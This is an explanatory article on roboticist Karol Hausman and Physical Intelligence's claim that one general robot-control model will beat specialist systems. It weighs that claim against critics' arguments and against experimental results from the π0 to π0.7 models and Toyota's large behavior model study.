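# Karol Hausman on generalist and specialist robots, and on when general-purpose robots will arrive

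## Who Karol Hausman is, and what "generalist" and "specialist" mean

Karol Hausman is a Polish roboticist and the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that he and six others founded in 2024 to develop AI models for controlling robots. He thinks one model trained on many robots and many tasks will do better than systems built for a single task. Peak XV, a venture capital firm, put this claim most strongly in *Physical Intelligence*, its summary of a talk he gave with his colleague Michael Equi, writing that such a model "will outperform any specialist system". That is the firm's wording, and Hausman may have put it more carefully. He has also spoken several times about how soon general-purpose robots could work in businesses and homes.

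### From Google to Physical Intelligence

Hausman earned engineering degrees in Warsaw and Munich and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California in 2018. According to The Generalist, a podcast that later interviewed him, a lecture by the robot-learning researcher Sergey Levine convinced him to change the direction of his doctoral research and turn to deep learning. According to The Org's *Karol Hausman*, he worked at Google from June 2018 to March 2024, most recently as head of robot manipulation (the use of arms and grippers to handle objects), and has been an adjunct professor at Stanford since 2021. He was interested in generality before the company existed, and wrote on his Google staff page, *Karol Hausman*, that he wanted robots to acquire "general-purpose skills with minimal supervision".

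Three Google projects from those years lead directly to his present work. In SayCan (2022), a large language model proposed the next step of a chore in words, and a second learned component scored each of the robot's existing skills on whether it could succeed in the current scene. The language model did not control the arm. RT-1, from later that year, was a single network trained on demonstrations of hundreds of tasks to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. For RT-2 (2023), the researchers took a model that had already learned from images and text on the web and taught it to output robot movements as well. An online profile, *Karol Hausman*, credits him with a leading part in both RT models and lists SayCan among his main contributions, though large teams produced all three.

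Levine, a co-founder, traces the company to another experiment, done about a year before the company began. He told Brian Heater in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that he and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data, trained one model on all of it and sent the model to a few of those labs, where on average it beat what each had developed for itself. Quan Vuong, who led that project, also co-founded the company, as did Chelsea Finn of Stanford, Brian Ichter of Google, the hardware engineer Adnan Esmail and the investor Lachy Groom.

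Physical Intelligence describes its aim as a model "that will control any robot to do any task". Hausman thinks robots are held back by their intelligence, not their hardware, so the company does not focus on building its own robot. Its models run on other manufacturers' machines, and since October 2026 outside developers have been able to adapt the models through an online service. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had no revenue and was negotiating new funding at a valuation of about $20 billion.

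### Specialists, generalists and the ground between them

A specialist is a system built for one task, usually on one kind of robot. Most working robots are specialists. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the post that introduced the company's first model, gives the example of an industrial arm that makes the same weld in the same spot on an assembly line. Engineers program the arm's motion by hand and arrange its surroundings so that the same motion always works. A neural network trained only to route cables, with data from the laboratory's own arm, is also a specialist, even though nobody programmed its motions by hand.

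A generalist is one model trained on many tasks and usually on many kinds of robot. π0 (pronounced "pi-zero") learned from public robot data and from Physical Intelligence's own recordings of eight different robots, some with one arm, some with two and some on wheels. From that one starting point, it can fold laundry, clear tables and assemble cardboard boxes. Roboticists call a robot's physical form (its arms, grippers, base and sensors) its *embodiment*. "Generalist" describes the model, not the embodiment. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader, a highly specialised machine, filling a dump truck in Utah with the help of the company's models.

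Most of the practical use so far falls between the welding arm and the model that does everything. *Fine-tuning* means further training of an already trained model on data from one task, robot or site. Physical Intelligence (2026) reported on two partner firms that had done this with π0.6, a later model: Weave Robotics, which folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses. Almond, a robot maker, needed four days with the new online service to get a model that smooths the edges of small metal parts for its own robots. These models have the broad training of a generalist but are used for narrow jobs, as a specialist is. If one of them beats a purpose-built system, that is evidence for broad training, but much weaker evidence that a single unmodified model could replace every specialist.

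*Zero-shot* performance is nearer the general end. It means that a robot does a task, or works in a place, without training data from that task or place. The term is unclear unless the writer specifies what the training data lacked. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that π0.7, a model from April 2026, folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. Its training data included folding, and it included the industrial arms doing other jobs, but it had no examples of the industrial arms folding.

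### How the models work: clearing a table

The company's models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a text instruction and output robot movements. Suppose the instruction is "clear the table", and a plate, a cup and a used napkin are on the table.

The starting point is a vision-language model, the kind of system behind chatbots that can discuss a photograph. For π0 the company chose a fairly small one, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Because it was already trained on web images and text, it can tell a cup from a napkin and associate napkins with rubbish without a robot having to handle every object in the world first.

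But a vision-language model outputs tokens, roughly fragments of words, one after another. Although that works for conversation, an arm needs smooth, continuous control, and the cup may slip before the next token arrives. In *From π0 to π0.7*, fusheng-ji treats this difficulty as the central tension in the series of models. The company therefore added a second component, the *action expert*, which uses the processed image and instruction to produce motor commands as plain numbers.

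The action expert works by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. Training begins with a recorded stretch of motion, *A*, say an arm reaching for the cup, and a list of random numbers of the same length, *ε*. The training program blends them:

*x* = *tA* + (1 − *t*)*ε*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real motion). The action expert has to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the motion, using the blend, the value of *t*, the camera images and the instruction. When the robot is working, there is no recorded *A*, so the model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted direction in a few small steps until the noise has become a movement that suits the scene. This method is useful because there are often several good movements. Some people reach for the cup from the left and some from the right, and a network that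 learned only the average would drive the gripper straight into it. With flow matching, one draw of noise can become a reach from the left and another a reach from the right.

π0 can send commands up to 50 times a second. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the company, said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview he gave together with Hausman, that the current models work out about 50 time steps in advance, which amounts to a second or two. For longer jobs they also split the instruction into subtasks in words. "Clear the table" might become "pick up the plate", and the action expert then produces the motion for that.

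One model can control different robot bodies more easily than one might expect. Levine told Automated that the model always outputs a list of the same length, about 38 numbers as he recalled, which is enough for the most complicated robot the company has used. For a simpler arm, zeros fill the unused places. The model gets no special description of the robot, so it has to infer what it is controlling from the camera images.

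These systems learn in stages, and *pre-training* is the first and broadest. People operate robots by remote control (*teleoperation*) while the system records the camera images and arm movements, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. The π0 recordings included clearing dishes, routing cables, packing envelopes and plugging in power plugs. The hope is that experience with one kind of object helps with the next.

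Fine-tuning comes second. For table clearing, the company gave π0 further high-quality examples of that job. On its own, the robot then stacked several dishes before moving them, and shook the rubbish off a plate before putting the plate in the dish bin.

The last stage is a form of reinforcement learning in which the robot learns from its own attempts. The company introduced it in November 2025 with a model called π*0.6. In our example, the robot would clear the table again and again, and a person would mark each attempt as a success or a failure, sometimes taking over to correct a mistake. The company would use these labels to train a *value function*, which estimates at any moment how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the robot grips the plate by the rim, further training would make that grip more likely if the estimate rises as the gripper closes, and less likely if it falls.

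The company tried the method on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Springenberg told Sequoia Capital that the value function could detect a badly angled coffee filter holder 30 or 40 steps before the robot failed to insert it. He also said that 30 to 50 corrected attempts were enough to stop the robot pressing the ground coffee far too hard. In this case, he said, getting better at pressing coffee did not make the robot better at building boxes. The method can be reused across tasks, but the improvement mostly does not transfer, which limits how general this last stage of training is. However, Springenberg expects data from many such jobs to feed back into pre-training and improve the common model.

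### Capability, generalization and performance

In the same interview Hausman divided the work of building robot intelligence into three problems, and tied each to one of the company's models.

*Capability* means that a model can learn any task for which people can collect data on some robot. Hausman considers this largely achieved, and credits π0, from October 2024. In the table example, a robot shown enough examples of clearing one particular table will learn to clear it.

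*Generalization* means handling situations that were not in the training data, such as a table in a stranger's kitchen with different crockery and lighting. His example is π0.5, a model from April 2025 that could attempt simple chores in homes it had never entered. He called generalization "still an open challenge" and said the only remedy known in machine learning is more diverse data. After the interview, the company released π0.7, which it described as a large step forward on generalization.

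*Performance* is whether the robot works well enough to be worth installing. It covers *reliability*, the share of attempts that succeed without human help, and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. A café would want its tables cleared quickly all through lunch. Hausman linked performance to π*0.6 and said that this problem, too, was not fully solved.

The division helps in reading his larger claim, because one kind of success can easily be mistaken for another. A video of a robot clearing a table once shows that it can do the task, but doesn't show whether it could do it somewhere else or two hundred times in a row. Hausman made a similar complaint about robot videos, including the company's own, saying that anyone can keep filming until they get the perfect take.

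### His main public statements

Hausman has explained his views mostly in conversation, often with investors in the company. He and Groom appeared on TBPN, a technology talk show, on 23 April 2025, the day after the release of π0.5. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) summarises that interview without separating the two men's answers, so its remarks on timing cannot safely be attributed to Hausman alone. In July 2025 he was a guest on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from Redpoint Ventures, one of the company's investors.

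The fullest record is the conversation with Springenberg on Training Data, Sequoia Capital's podcast. Metacast's *Training General Robots for Any Task* (2026) dates the episode to 6 January 2026, but the speakers treat 2025 as the current year, so they evidently recorded it earlier. Sequoia is also an investor, and its *Physical Intelligence* dates the partnership to 2024. The hosts were therefore not disinterested, though they did press him, notably on why robots should arrive any faster than self-driving cars had. The Generalist podcast, whose name is unrelated to the technical term, followed in March 2026.

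The Peak XV talk is harder to date. According to the firm's summary, Hausman gave it at an event called Peak XV & Surge Immersion. This was probably the 2026 edition, which Peak XV held in San Francisco from 25 to 27 February, though the advertised line-up of speakers does not include him.

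## The argument that one general model will win

### Three readings of the claim

Peak XV's phrase "will outperform any specialist system" doesn't specify whether engineers may fine-tune the general model first. On the *untuned reading*, the model beats a purpose-built system at that system's own job straight after pre-training. On the *tuned reading*, engineers train the general model further on data from the job, and it then beats a system built from scratch for that job. On the *company reading*, a firm pursuing generality will outdo firms that pick one application.

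Hausman did not go as far as the untuned reading when he spoke to Sequoia Capital. He came closest when he said that the company sees "tasks that appear zero shot" as pre-training grows, but a robot may manage an unpractised task and still do it much worse than a specialist. In the same answer he said that more pre-training makes it "much easier to onboard any new task", which fits the tuned reading. His company, Physical Intelligence, had already made the tuned claim outright in 2024, when it wrote that engineers could specialise a generalist with "only modest amounts of data" and that generalist models had previously beaten specialists at the specialists' own tasks. Hausman also supported the company reading when he said that the benefits of solving physical intelligence "will far outweigh any single applications" the company could choose now.

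Hausman argues that robots lack intelligence, not hardware, and that engineers cannot write that intelligence by hand but broad training can supply it. He also argues that a company that settles on one application too early will never build that intelligence.

### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Hausman's main evidence is that more than a decade ago, people could clean an entire house by remotely operating a robot. The same arms and grippers fail without a human operator, so he concludes that robots lack intelligence. In his view, a firm that designs a new robot for each job is therefore working on the wrong problem.

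This is a good argument about tasks that somebody has done by remote control, but the same test can count against him on other tasks. If a skilled operator cannot do a job through a robot, the hardware or the remote link may be at fault, and a better model will not necessarily help.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and warehouse robots, thinks many jobs are like this because they depend on touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, and remote operators get almost none of that information from a robot. They hardly need it to fold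 towels, because they can see what they are doing, but it matters a great deal when they have to find the right object in the inside pocket of a bag.

Brooks also objects that nobody has made jointed robot fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs. The usual robot hand is still the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s. A remote-controlled demonstration doesn't show that this problem or the problem of cost has been solved, because a robot that can clean a house once may still wear out too soon or be too expensive to buy.

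Sonya Huang of Sequoia put a version of the hardware objection to Hausman, citing Tesla's new robot hand and the job of peeling and dicing an onion. He agreed that hands had improved a lot in a few years. But he said that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables long before if they had been intelligent enough, and that even on simple robots the models still fall short of a human operator, so hands are not yet the limit. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagrees with Hausman about much else but offers him some support on grippers. The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG* lists among its topics why simple grippers often do better than human-like hands.

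Brooks mainly criticises firms that train human-shaped robots from videos of people, whereas Physical Intelligence relies heavily on motions recorded from robots. He also expects robots of many different shapes to do specialised jobs, which Hausman could accept, since one model might control them all. The objection about touch is harder to answer. Hausman's premise is convincing for folding, packing and clearing tables, where cameras and a gripper are enough, but he has not shown that it holds for work people do by feel.

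### Rules, modules and end-to-end learning

Hausman thinks the history of robotics shows that engineers can't hand-code the intelligence that robots lack. They began by trying to write code for every situation, but there were too many. They also split the problem into perception, planning and control, which grew into separate research communities with their own conferences. When machine learning arrived, researchers replaced the hand-written parts with learned ones but kept the split.

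Hausman blames the split between perception, planning and control. In a system split this way, the perception module passes on the position of a glass, the planner works out a path to it, and the controller moves the arm. If the position is slightly wrong, the planner can't detect the error. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg told Luisa Rodriguez that a small error of this kind can make a robot crash into a wine glass. With a crumpled shirt, it isn't even clear what "position" the perception module should pass on. An *end-to-end* network avoids this by converting camera images directly into movements, and training determines what information passes between its layers.

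However, a specialist can also learn end to end, such as a network trained only to route cables, so this part of the argument counts only against hand-engineered specialists. Hausman's case for generality also depends on the limits of end-to-end learning, which needs a great deal of data and often failed when a task required common sense. That is why he and his colleagues turned to models already trained on the web.

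Brooks thinks the famous successes of end-to-end learning relied on more human design than their admirers believe. In speech recognition, engineers cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate its frequencies before the learning starts. For image labelling, they based the structure of the networks on animal vision. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Physical Intelligence's models also have some human-designed structure, because they choose a subtask in words before producing the motion for it. Hausman's history is a strong argument against interfaces that throw away information, but a weaker one against engineering in general.

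### The comparison with language models

The hope that broad training will help robots with each narrow job comes largely from language models. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do much else without training for each task. Physical Intelligence argued in 2024 that language models had overtaken narrower systems because they could draw on everything they had learned before. By the same reasoning, a robot model that has already handled cups, boxes and shirts should start a new job well ahead of one that has handled nothing.

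Hausman added that after the company released some of its models openly, outsiders applied them to driving, surgical robots and agriculture. He finds it hopeful that one model can handle such different data, though he admits that "we don't fully understand" why it can. These uses show that the model is adaptable, but not that practice at making coffee improves a robot's driving. Testing that would require training a second model without the coffee data and comparing the two.

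Even people who accept the comparison with language disagree about what the general model should be. Generalist AI, a rival company unrelated to the podcast, builds its robot model from scratch. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, the company believes that once there is enough good robot data, what a model has already learned from the web does more harm than good. It gets much of its data from people wearing sensors as they work.

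Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general language model, briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of π0.5. π0.5 was by then well over a year old, and Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is far too slow for most robot work. But if such models become fast enough, Hausman's argument could count against his own company, Physical Intelligence, because its model only controls robots and would be a specialist compared with OpenAI's.

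### Where the robot data would come from

Language models had the web to learn from, but Physical Intelligence conceded in 2024 that there is "no such treasure trove of robot data". In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025), citing Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. He concludes that, at that pace, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

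If robots around the world add *r* years of usable data every year, closing the gap takes 100,000/*r* years. Ambi Robotics, a maker of package-sorting machines that Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years. At that rate, *r* is 5.5 and closing the gap would take about 18,000 years. With 10,000 robots recording around the clock, it would take ten years. How much data robots need is also uncertain. Starting with a model trained on web data should reduce the amount, but Goldberg expects robots to need more than language models did because movement is more complicated than text. He told Rodriguez that a sentence is a single string of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000, while a hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways at once.

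He sees little hope of a shortcut. Eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data, he pointed out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Hausman agrees about simulation. He said that walking mostly requires a good model of the robot's own body, while handling objects requires a model of everything the robot might touch.

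Both men want the data to come from robots doing useful work, but they disagree about how to get the robots working. Goldberg would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which uses separate modules, geometry and step-by-step algorithms that engineers can test and repair one at a time. A robot built this way can become reliable enough to sell. Once it is working, it collects data that improves it and helps it learn a related skill, as when Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg accepts that general, fully learned models will win in the end, but he disagrees about how to get there and how long it will take.

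Hausman replies that the current data shortage belongs to a "bootstrap phase", in which "anything goes", whether teleoperation, simulation, human videos or handheld devices. The aim in this phase is only to make the models good enough to deploy. Once robots are deployed, customers pay for their work, so the cost of collecting data is "basically negative". He thinks the supply will eventually be much bigger than the internet.

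Some early support for this comes from the laundromat where Weave Robotics uses π0.6. Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that adding Weave's own data to pre-training had cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by half. This shows that data from a job can improve performance on the same job, but not that a year of folding teaches a robot to pack boxes. Hausman said that performance on the company's test tasks stopped improving when his team just collected more data of the same kind. A fleet of robots would have to do many different jobs before its data was about as varied as the web's.

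He also rejects the mixture that Goldberg recommends. He told Sequoia that some people want to build known rules, such as Newtonian physics, into a model so that it doesn't have to learn them. In his experience, this limits what the model can learn: "I don't think there's the best of both worlds." He compared robots to humans and crows, which start out helpless and learn a great deal, rather than to deer, which he said are born nearly as clever as they will ever be.

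This answers only part of Goldberg's case, because putting physics inside a network is different from running a learned model alongside a conventional motion planner. Ambi has used the second approach to sort more than 100 million packages, and Goldberg has been told that Waymo's robotaxis work in a similar way. Hausman may be right that such systems will hit a limit, but he offered no experiment to show it, and Goldberg needs them to last only long enough to collect the data. Other roboticists are divided too. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, several debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the view that the field will probably need both data and models, and that it "remains unsettled" which will take the lead.

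### The danger of picking an application

Goldberg plans to begin with one job and expand. Hausman thinks this approach leads robotics companies away from their original goals. He said they start with a grand vision, but "as soon as you pick an application", they are "kind of stuck". A customer wants one job to work soon, and the quickest fix is usually one that works only for that job, such as a special rule or a custom gripper. After enough of these fixes, the company makes warehouse picking robots "and that's it". The Generalist's host went further, writing that the scaling seen in language will reach robots only if companies resist "every commercial pressure" to specialise. Hausman is open to applications later, once the technology is general enough.

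Ambi's record fits this only in part. The company did move beyond its first task, since stacking is very different from sorting, but it still handles packages in warehouses and postal centres. Waymo fits Hausman's description better, since it has spent many years on driving. But driving is such a large application that a company can specialise in it and still build an enormous business, as Alfred Lin of Sequoia pointed out when he asked Hausman about robotaxis.

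Some newer firms limit the type of robot they build or the industries they serve, but not to a single task. A former AI lead for Tesla's humanoid Optimus robot has co-founded one such firm, according to The Information's *Former Tesla Optimus Lead is Launching an Industrial Robot Startup*. It is developing non-humanoid robots for a variety of skilled jobs in manufacturing and aerospace.

Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026) describes Ultra's robot as a stationary machine with two arms and grippers like forklift prongs. It cannot walk or open a door, but it has packed more than 500,000 online orders, and warehouses pay for it by the month. Ultra runs Physical Intelligence's models, fine-tuned for packing, even though it looks like the kind of company Hausman warns against. The company says each new generation of the models has worked better than the last.

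Physical Intelligence now depends on companies like this. When it opened its online service in October 2026, it wrote that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each "requires an entire company", and offered to save those companies from solving robot intelligence from scratch. Hausman had told Sequoia that he didn't yet know whether his firm would sell models, robots or complete services. The arrangement fits his hope that a general model will lead to many products. It also weakens the company reading, because the specialists are now his customers.

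A specialist could therefore win commercially even if the tuned reading is true. It can rent the better model and keep the robots, the customers, and the staff who step in when something goes wrong, all of which the model's maker lacks. It can also do without the model. When Physical Intelligence announced π0.5, it said that methods with only weak generalization "can be very successful" in a building where nothing unexpected happens, a passage quoted in *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain*. A welding arm, for example, gains little from being able to fold shirts. It also doesn't need a network connection, which caused problems for some early users of the company's online service.

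Price can also outweigh skill. Suppose a purpose-built robot costs $4,000 a month and packs 20,000 orders, or 20 cents an order. A rival with a better model packs 22,000 but costs $5,000, or about 23 cents an order. The warehouse would still choose the purpose-built robot.

Generality is more useful for jobs that are too small or change too often for anyone to build a machine for them. Springenberg gave Sequoia the example of folding cardboard boxes for chocolates, which a small business might want a robot to do but could not afford to automate in the traditional way. One shipment of cardboard was badly perforated, so the sheets stuck together and there were two on the table instead of one. After further training on such cases, the robot learned to separate them and put the extra one back.

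## What experiments show about generalists and specialists

A fair comparison between a generalist and a specialist uses the same task, the same robot and the same data from that task. The specialist also has to be strong, or the generalist may win only because its designers used a newer kind of network.

The number of trials matters too. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If it succeeds in 40 of 50, the range is 66% to 90%. Physical Intelligence ran 10 trials per task for π0 and π0.5, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. The company was also testing its own models, and Hausman co-authored the papers on π0, π0.5, π*0.6 and π0.7.

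Many of the published scores give partial credit. A robot that clears half the dishes gets 0.5, so it can have a respectable average even if it rarely finishes the job.

### Fine-tuned generalists against single-task models

In October 2024, Physical Intelligence ran an early test of Hausman's claim as it applies to fine-tuned generalists. It fine-tuned π0 on five new tasks. Stacking bowls and folding towels resembled tasks the model had already trained on, while replacing a roll of paper towels did not. The company compared π0 with other methods, including ACT and Diffusion Policy, which are designed to learn delicate tasks from small datasets. Levine and Finn had helped develop ACT before they co-founded the company. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned only from the data for each task, whereas π0 also had its pre-training.

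π0 generally did better, but its lead depended on how much data there was. When the task was to put a plastic container in a microwave, π0 was clearly ahead after one hour of demonstrations. After five hours, the single-task methods had roughly caught up.

These rivals also used different networks from π0, so the company trained π0's own network on the task data without the robot pre-training. The pre-trained version was often better, sometimes by a factor of two. The gains were especially large on harder jobs, such as assembling boxes, where the pre-trained version did best after fine-tuning and earned more than half the available points. The simplest jobs took 5 hours of new demonstrations, but the most complex took 100 or more, which is a lot to describe as "only modest amounts of data", as the company does.

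Researchers outside the company ran a more careful test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) trained a generalist on about 1,700 hours of robot data, including the institute's own recordings of more than 500 tasks. The team compared it with single-task models of the same design, so that any difference would come from the broad training.

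The robot operators didn't know which model was in control, and the models took turns in random order. Before each trial, the operator arranged the objects on the table to match an image of the intended starting scene. Each real-world task had 50 trials per model, and simulated tasks normally had 200. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because two models are difficult to tell apart if both nearly always succeed.

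The table shows the results for tasks that were in the generalist's pre-training data. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the single-task model.

| Setting | Comparisons | Fine-tuned generalist | Untuned generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar conditions | 16 | 3 better, 12 unclear, 1 worse | 3 better, 9 unclear, 4 worse |
| Simulation, changed conditions | 16 | 10 better, 5 unclear, 1 worse | 4 better, 10 unclear, 2 worse |
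| Real robots, both conditions | 8 | 4 better, 4 unclear, 0 worse | 0 better, 5 unclear, 3 worse |

When the team combined the tasks, the fine-tuned generalist beat the single-task models in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, its advantage grew when conditions changed, which suggests that broad training makes a robot less sensitive to such changes. But it succeeded only 33.5% of the time at turning a cup upside down in simulation, and, oddly, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of the 200 trials.

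The Toyota team then tried long jobs that the generalist had not seen in pre-training, such as slicing an apple and fitting a rotor to a bicycle. On five of these jobs with real robots, the fine-tuned generalist succeeded significantly more often than the single-task model on two and got significantly further on four. The single-task model never finished setting a breakfast table, even with all the demonstrations, and the generalist got further with only 15% of them. In simulation, the generalist needed less than 30% of the task data to match a model trained from scratch.

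This is good evidence for the tuned reading for new jobs with little data, but weaker evidence for jobs with plenty. The team noted that a model with less pre-training might be enough when the task has a lot of its own data, which fits what happened with π0 and the microwave. A warehouse operator with years of recordings of one job may therefore gain less from a generalist than a small business automating something for the first time.

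### How much robots learn from other robots and tasks

Variety in the training data doesn't always help. In October 2024, Physical Intelligence also tested several models on clearing a table without any fine-tuning. π0 scored 0.971, and a smaller version that had not started from a vision-language model scored 0.443. OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, scored 0.343 when trained only on data from the type of arm in the test, and 0 when trained on data from all the robots.

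Training on data from the extra robots had made OpenVLA worse. Physical Intelligence blamed the model's design, because OpenVLA cannot plan a short sequence of movements at once or send commands at a high rate. OpenVLA also had less training than π0, but a version of π0 with no more training steps still beat it. The smaller π0's result is harder to interpret, because that model was smaller than the full one and also lacked its web knowledge. All these models were generalists trained on several tasks, so the test is little evidence about specialists, but it does show that broader training data helps only a model that can learn from it.

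π0.5 provided better evidence that one robot can benefit from another's experience. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from elsewhere, including fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots and the web. In three real homes that were new to it, the model put dishes in sinks, laundry in baskets and household items in drawers. It also made mistakes, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

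The researchers then removed parts of the training data and tested the resulting models in mock homes. Performance fell significantly when they removed either the fixed arms' data or the laboratory data, and fell further when they removed both. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the chores, but it made the robot much worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object when asked for them.

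Black and colleagues also tested whether experience in many other places could replace data from the test homes. They trained one model on recordings from the test homes themselves, as a specialist firm might do for a client's building. It did about as well as a model that had seen 104 other locations and none of the test homes. Both models had gone through the broad first stage of training. A model that skipped that stage and trained only on data from the test homes did significantly worse. For an unfamiliar home, then, broad experience could replace local data, but not the other way round. π0.5 had a second stage of training devoted to household work, so the chores themselves were not new.

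Removing a dataset leaves a model with less data as well as less variety, which makes it hard to tell which loss matters. To separate the two, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one version of their model without the 20% of the robot data with the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks for which the researchers had collected no data, the version without the most varied data did significantly worse, although both had the same amount. This is the best evidence in the company's papers that practice at some tasks helps with others.

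The same paper describes how π0.7 folded shirts zero-shot on industrial arms. These were longer and heavier than the arms used to collect most of the folding data, and they stood at the sides of the table. Human operators of the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 reached straight down with the industrial arms, a motion that better suited their shape. A second model generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and π0.7 used them as targets.

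For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold a shirt by remote control with the same arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, but none had folded a shirt with that robot, and each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7. That is an impressive transfer from one robot to another, though the operators would probably have improved with practice. The test also doesn't show whether π0.7 would have beaten a specialist trained on folding data from those arms, because nobody trained one.

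### Practice on a single task

Experiments with reinforcement learning show how much a robot can gain from training for one job. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of a general model to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. The robot had strict time limits of 200 seconds to make a double espresso and 500 seconds to take a crumpled button-up shirt from a basket, fold it and stack it.

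Compared with training on demonstrations alone, practice more than doubled the same model's throughput on making espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved its failures. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the harder laundry one. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The improvement took many attempts. For boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous trials and 360 with human intervention in each of two rounds. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%.

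Springenberg conceded that practice with coffee did not carry over to boxes, so at this stage the company was in effect producing specialists from a common starting point. It compared them with its own earlier models, not with specialists built from scratch, so the results don't test the tuned reading. They did count against the untuned reading at the time, because the general model performed much worse than its fine-tuned copies.

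### One model without fine-tuning

π0.7 narrowed that gap in April 2026. Without fine-tuning for any single task, it performed about as well as the specialised copies of π*0.6 at espresso, boxes and laundry. It had higher throughput than they did on boxes and on the harder laundry task.

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on three tasks from the company's Robot Olympics experiments of December 2025, which used household challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The robot had to make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a self-closing door. π0.7's scores closely matched those of π0.6 versions that the company had fine-tuned for the individual tasks. The scores included partial credit. The sandwich was worth nine points, with separate points for opening the jar, spreading the peanut butter and cutting the bread, so the robot could score highly without finishing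 the sandwich.

Part of the improvement came from the way the company labelled its data. Each recording of a robot could carry labels for how long the task took, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model could then learn from clumsy attempts without treating them as examples to copy. When the robot was working, the researchers asked the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. In a separate experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, a model with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality demonstrations, while a model without the labels could get worse.

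However, π0.7 had also learned from the specialists it was compared with. Its training data included attempts that the π*0.6 models had made during reinforcement learning. A version of π0.7 trained without any data from robots' autonomous attempts did worse at espresso, boxes and laundry, particularly in throughput. So a specialist had to be trained to make coffee before the generalist could do it that well. Even so, the result supports Springenberg's hope that practice on separate jobs would eventually improve the common model, and one model is easier to maintain than a collection of specialists.

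π0.7 was less reliable on work it had not practised. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks but range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also admit that it is hard to know what counts as new, because such a large dataset may contain similar actions under other labels.

For long, unfamiliar jobs, the robot needed more than a simple request. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train a second model to direct π0.7, and the robot did the job by itself about as well as it had with a human coach. This required no new recordings of arm movements, so it may be much less work than ordinary fine-tuning, but somebody still had to teach the task.

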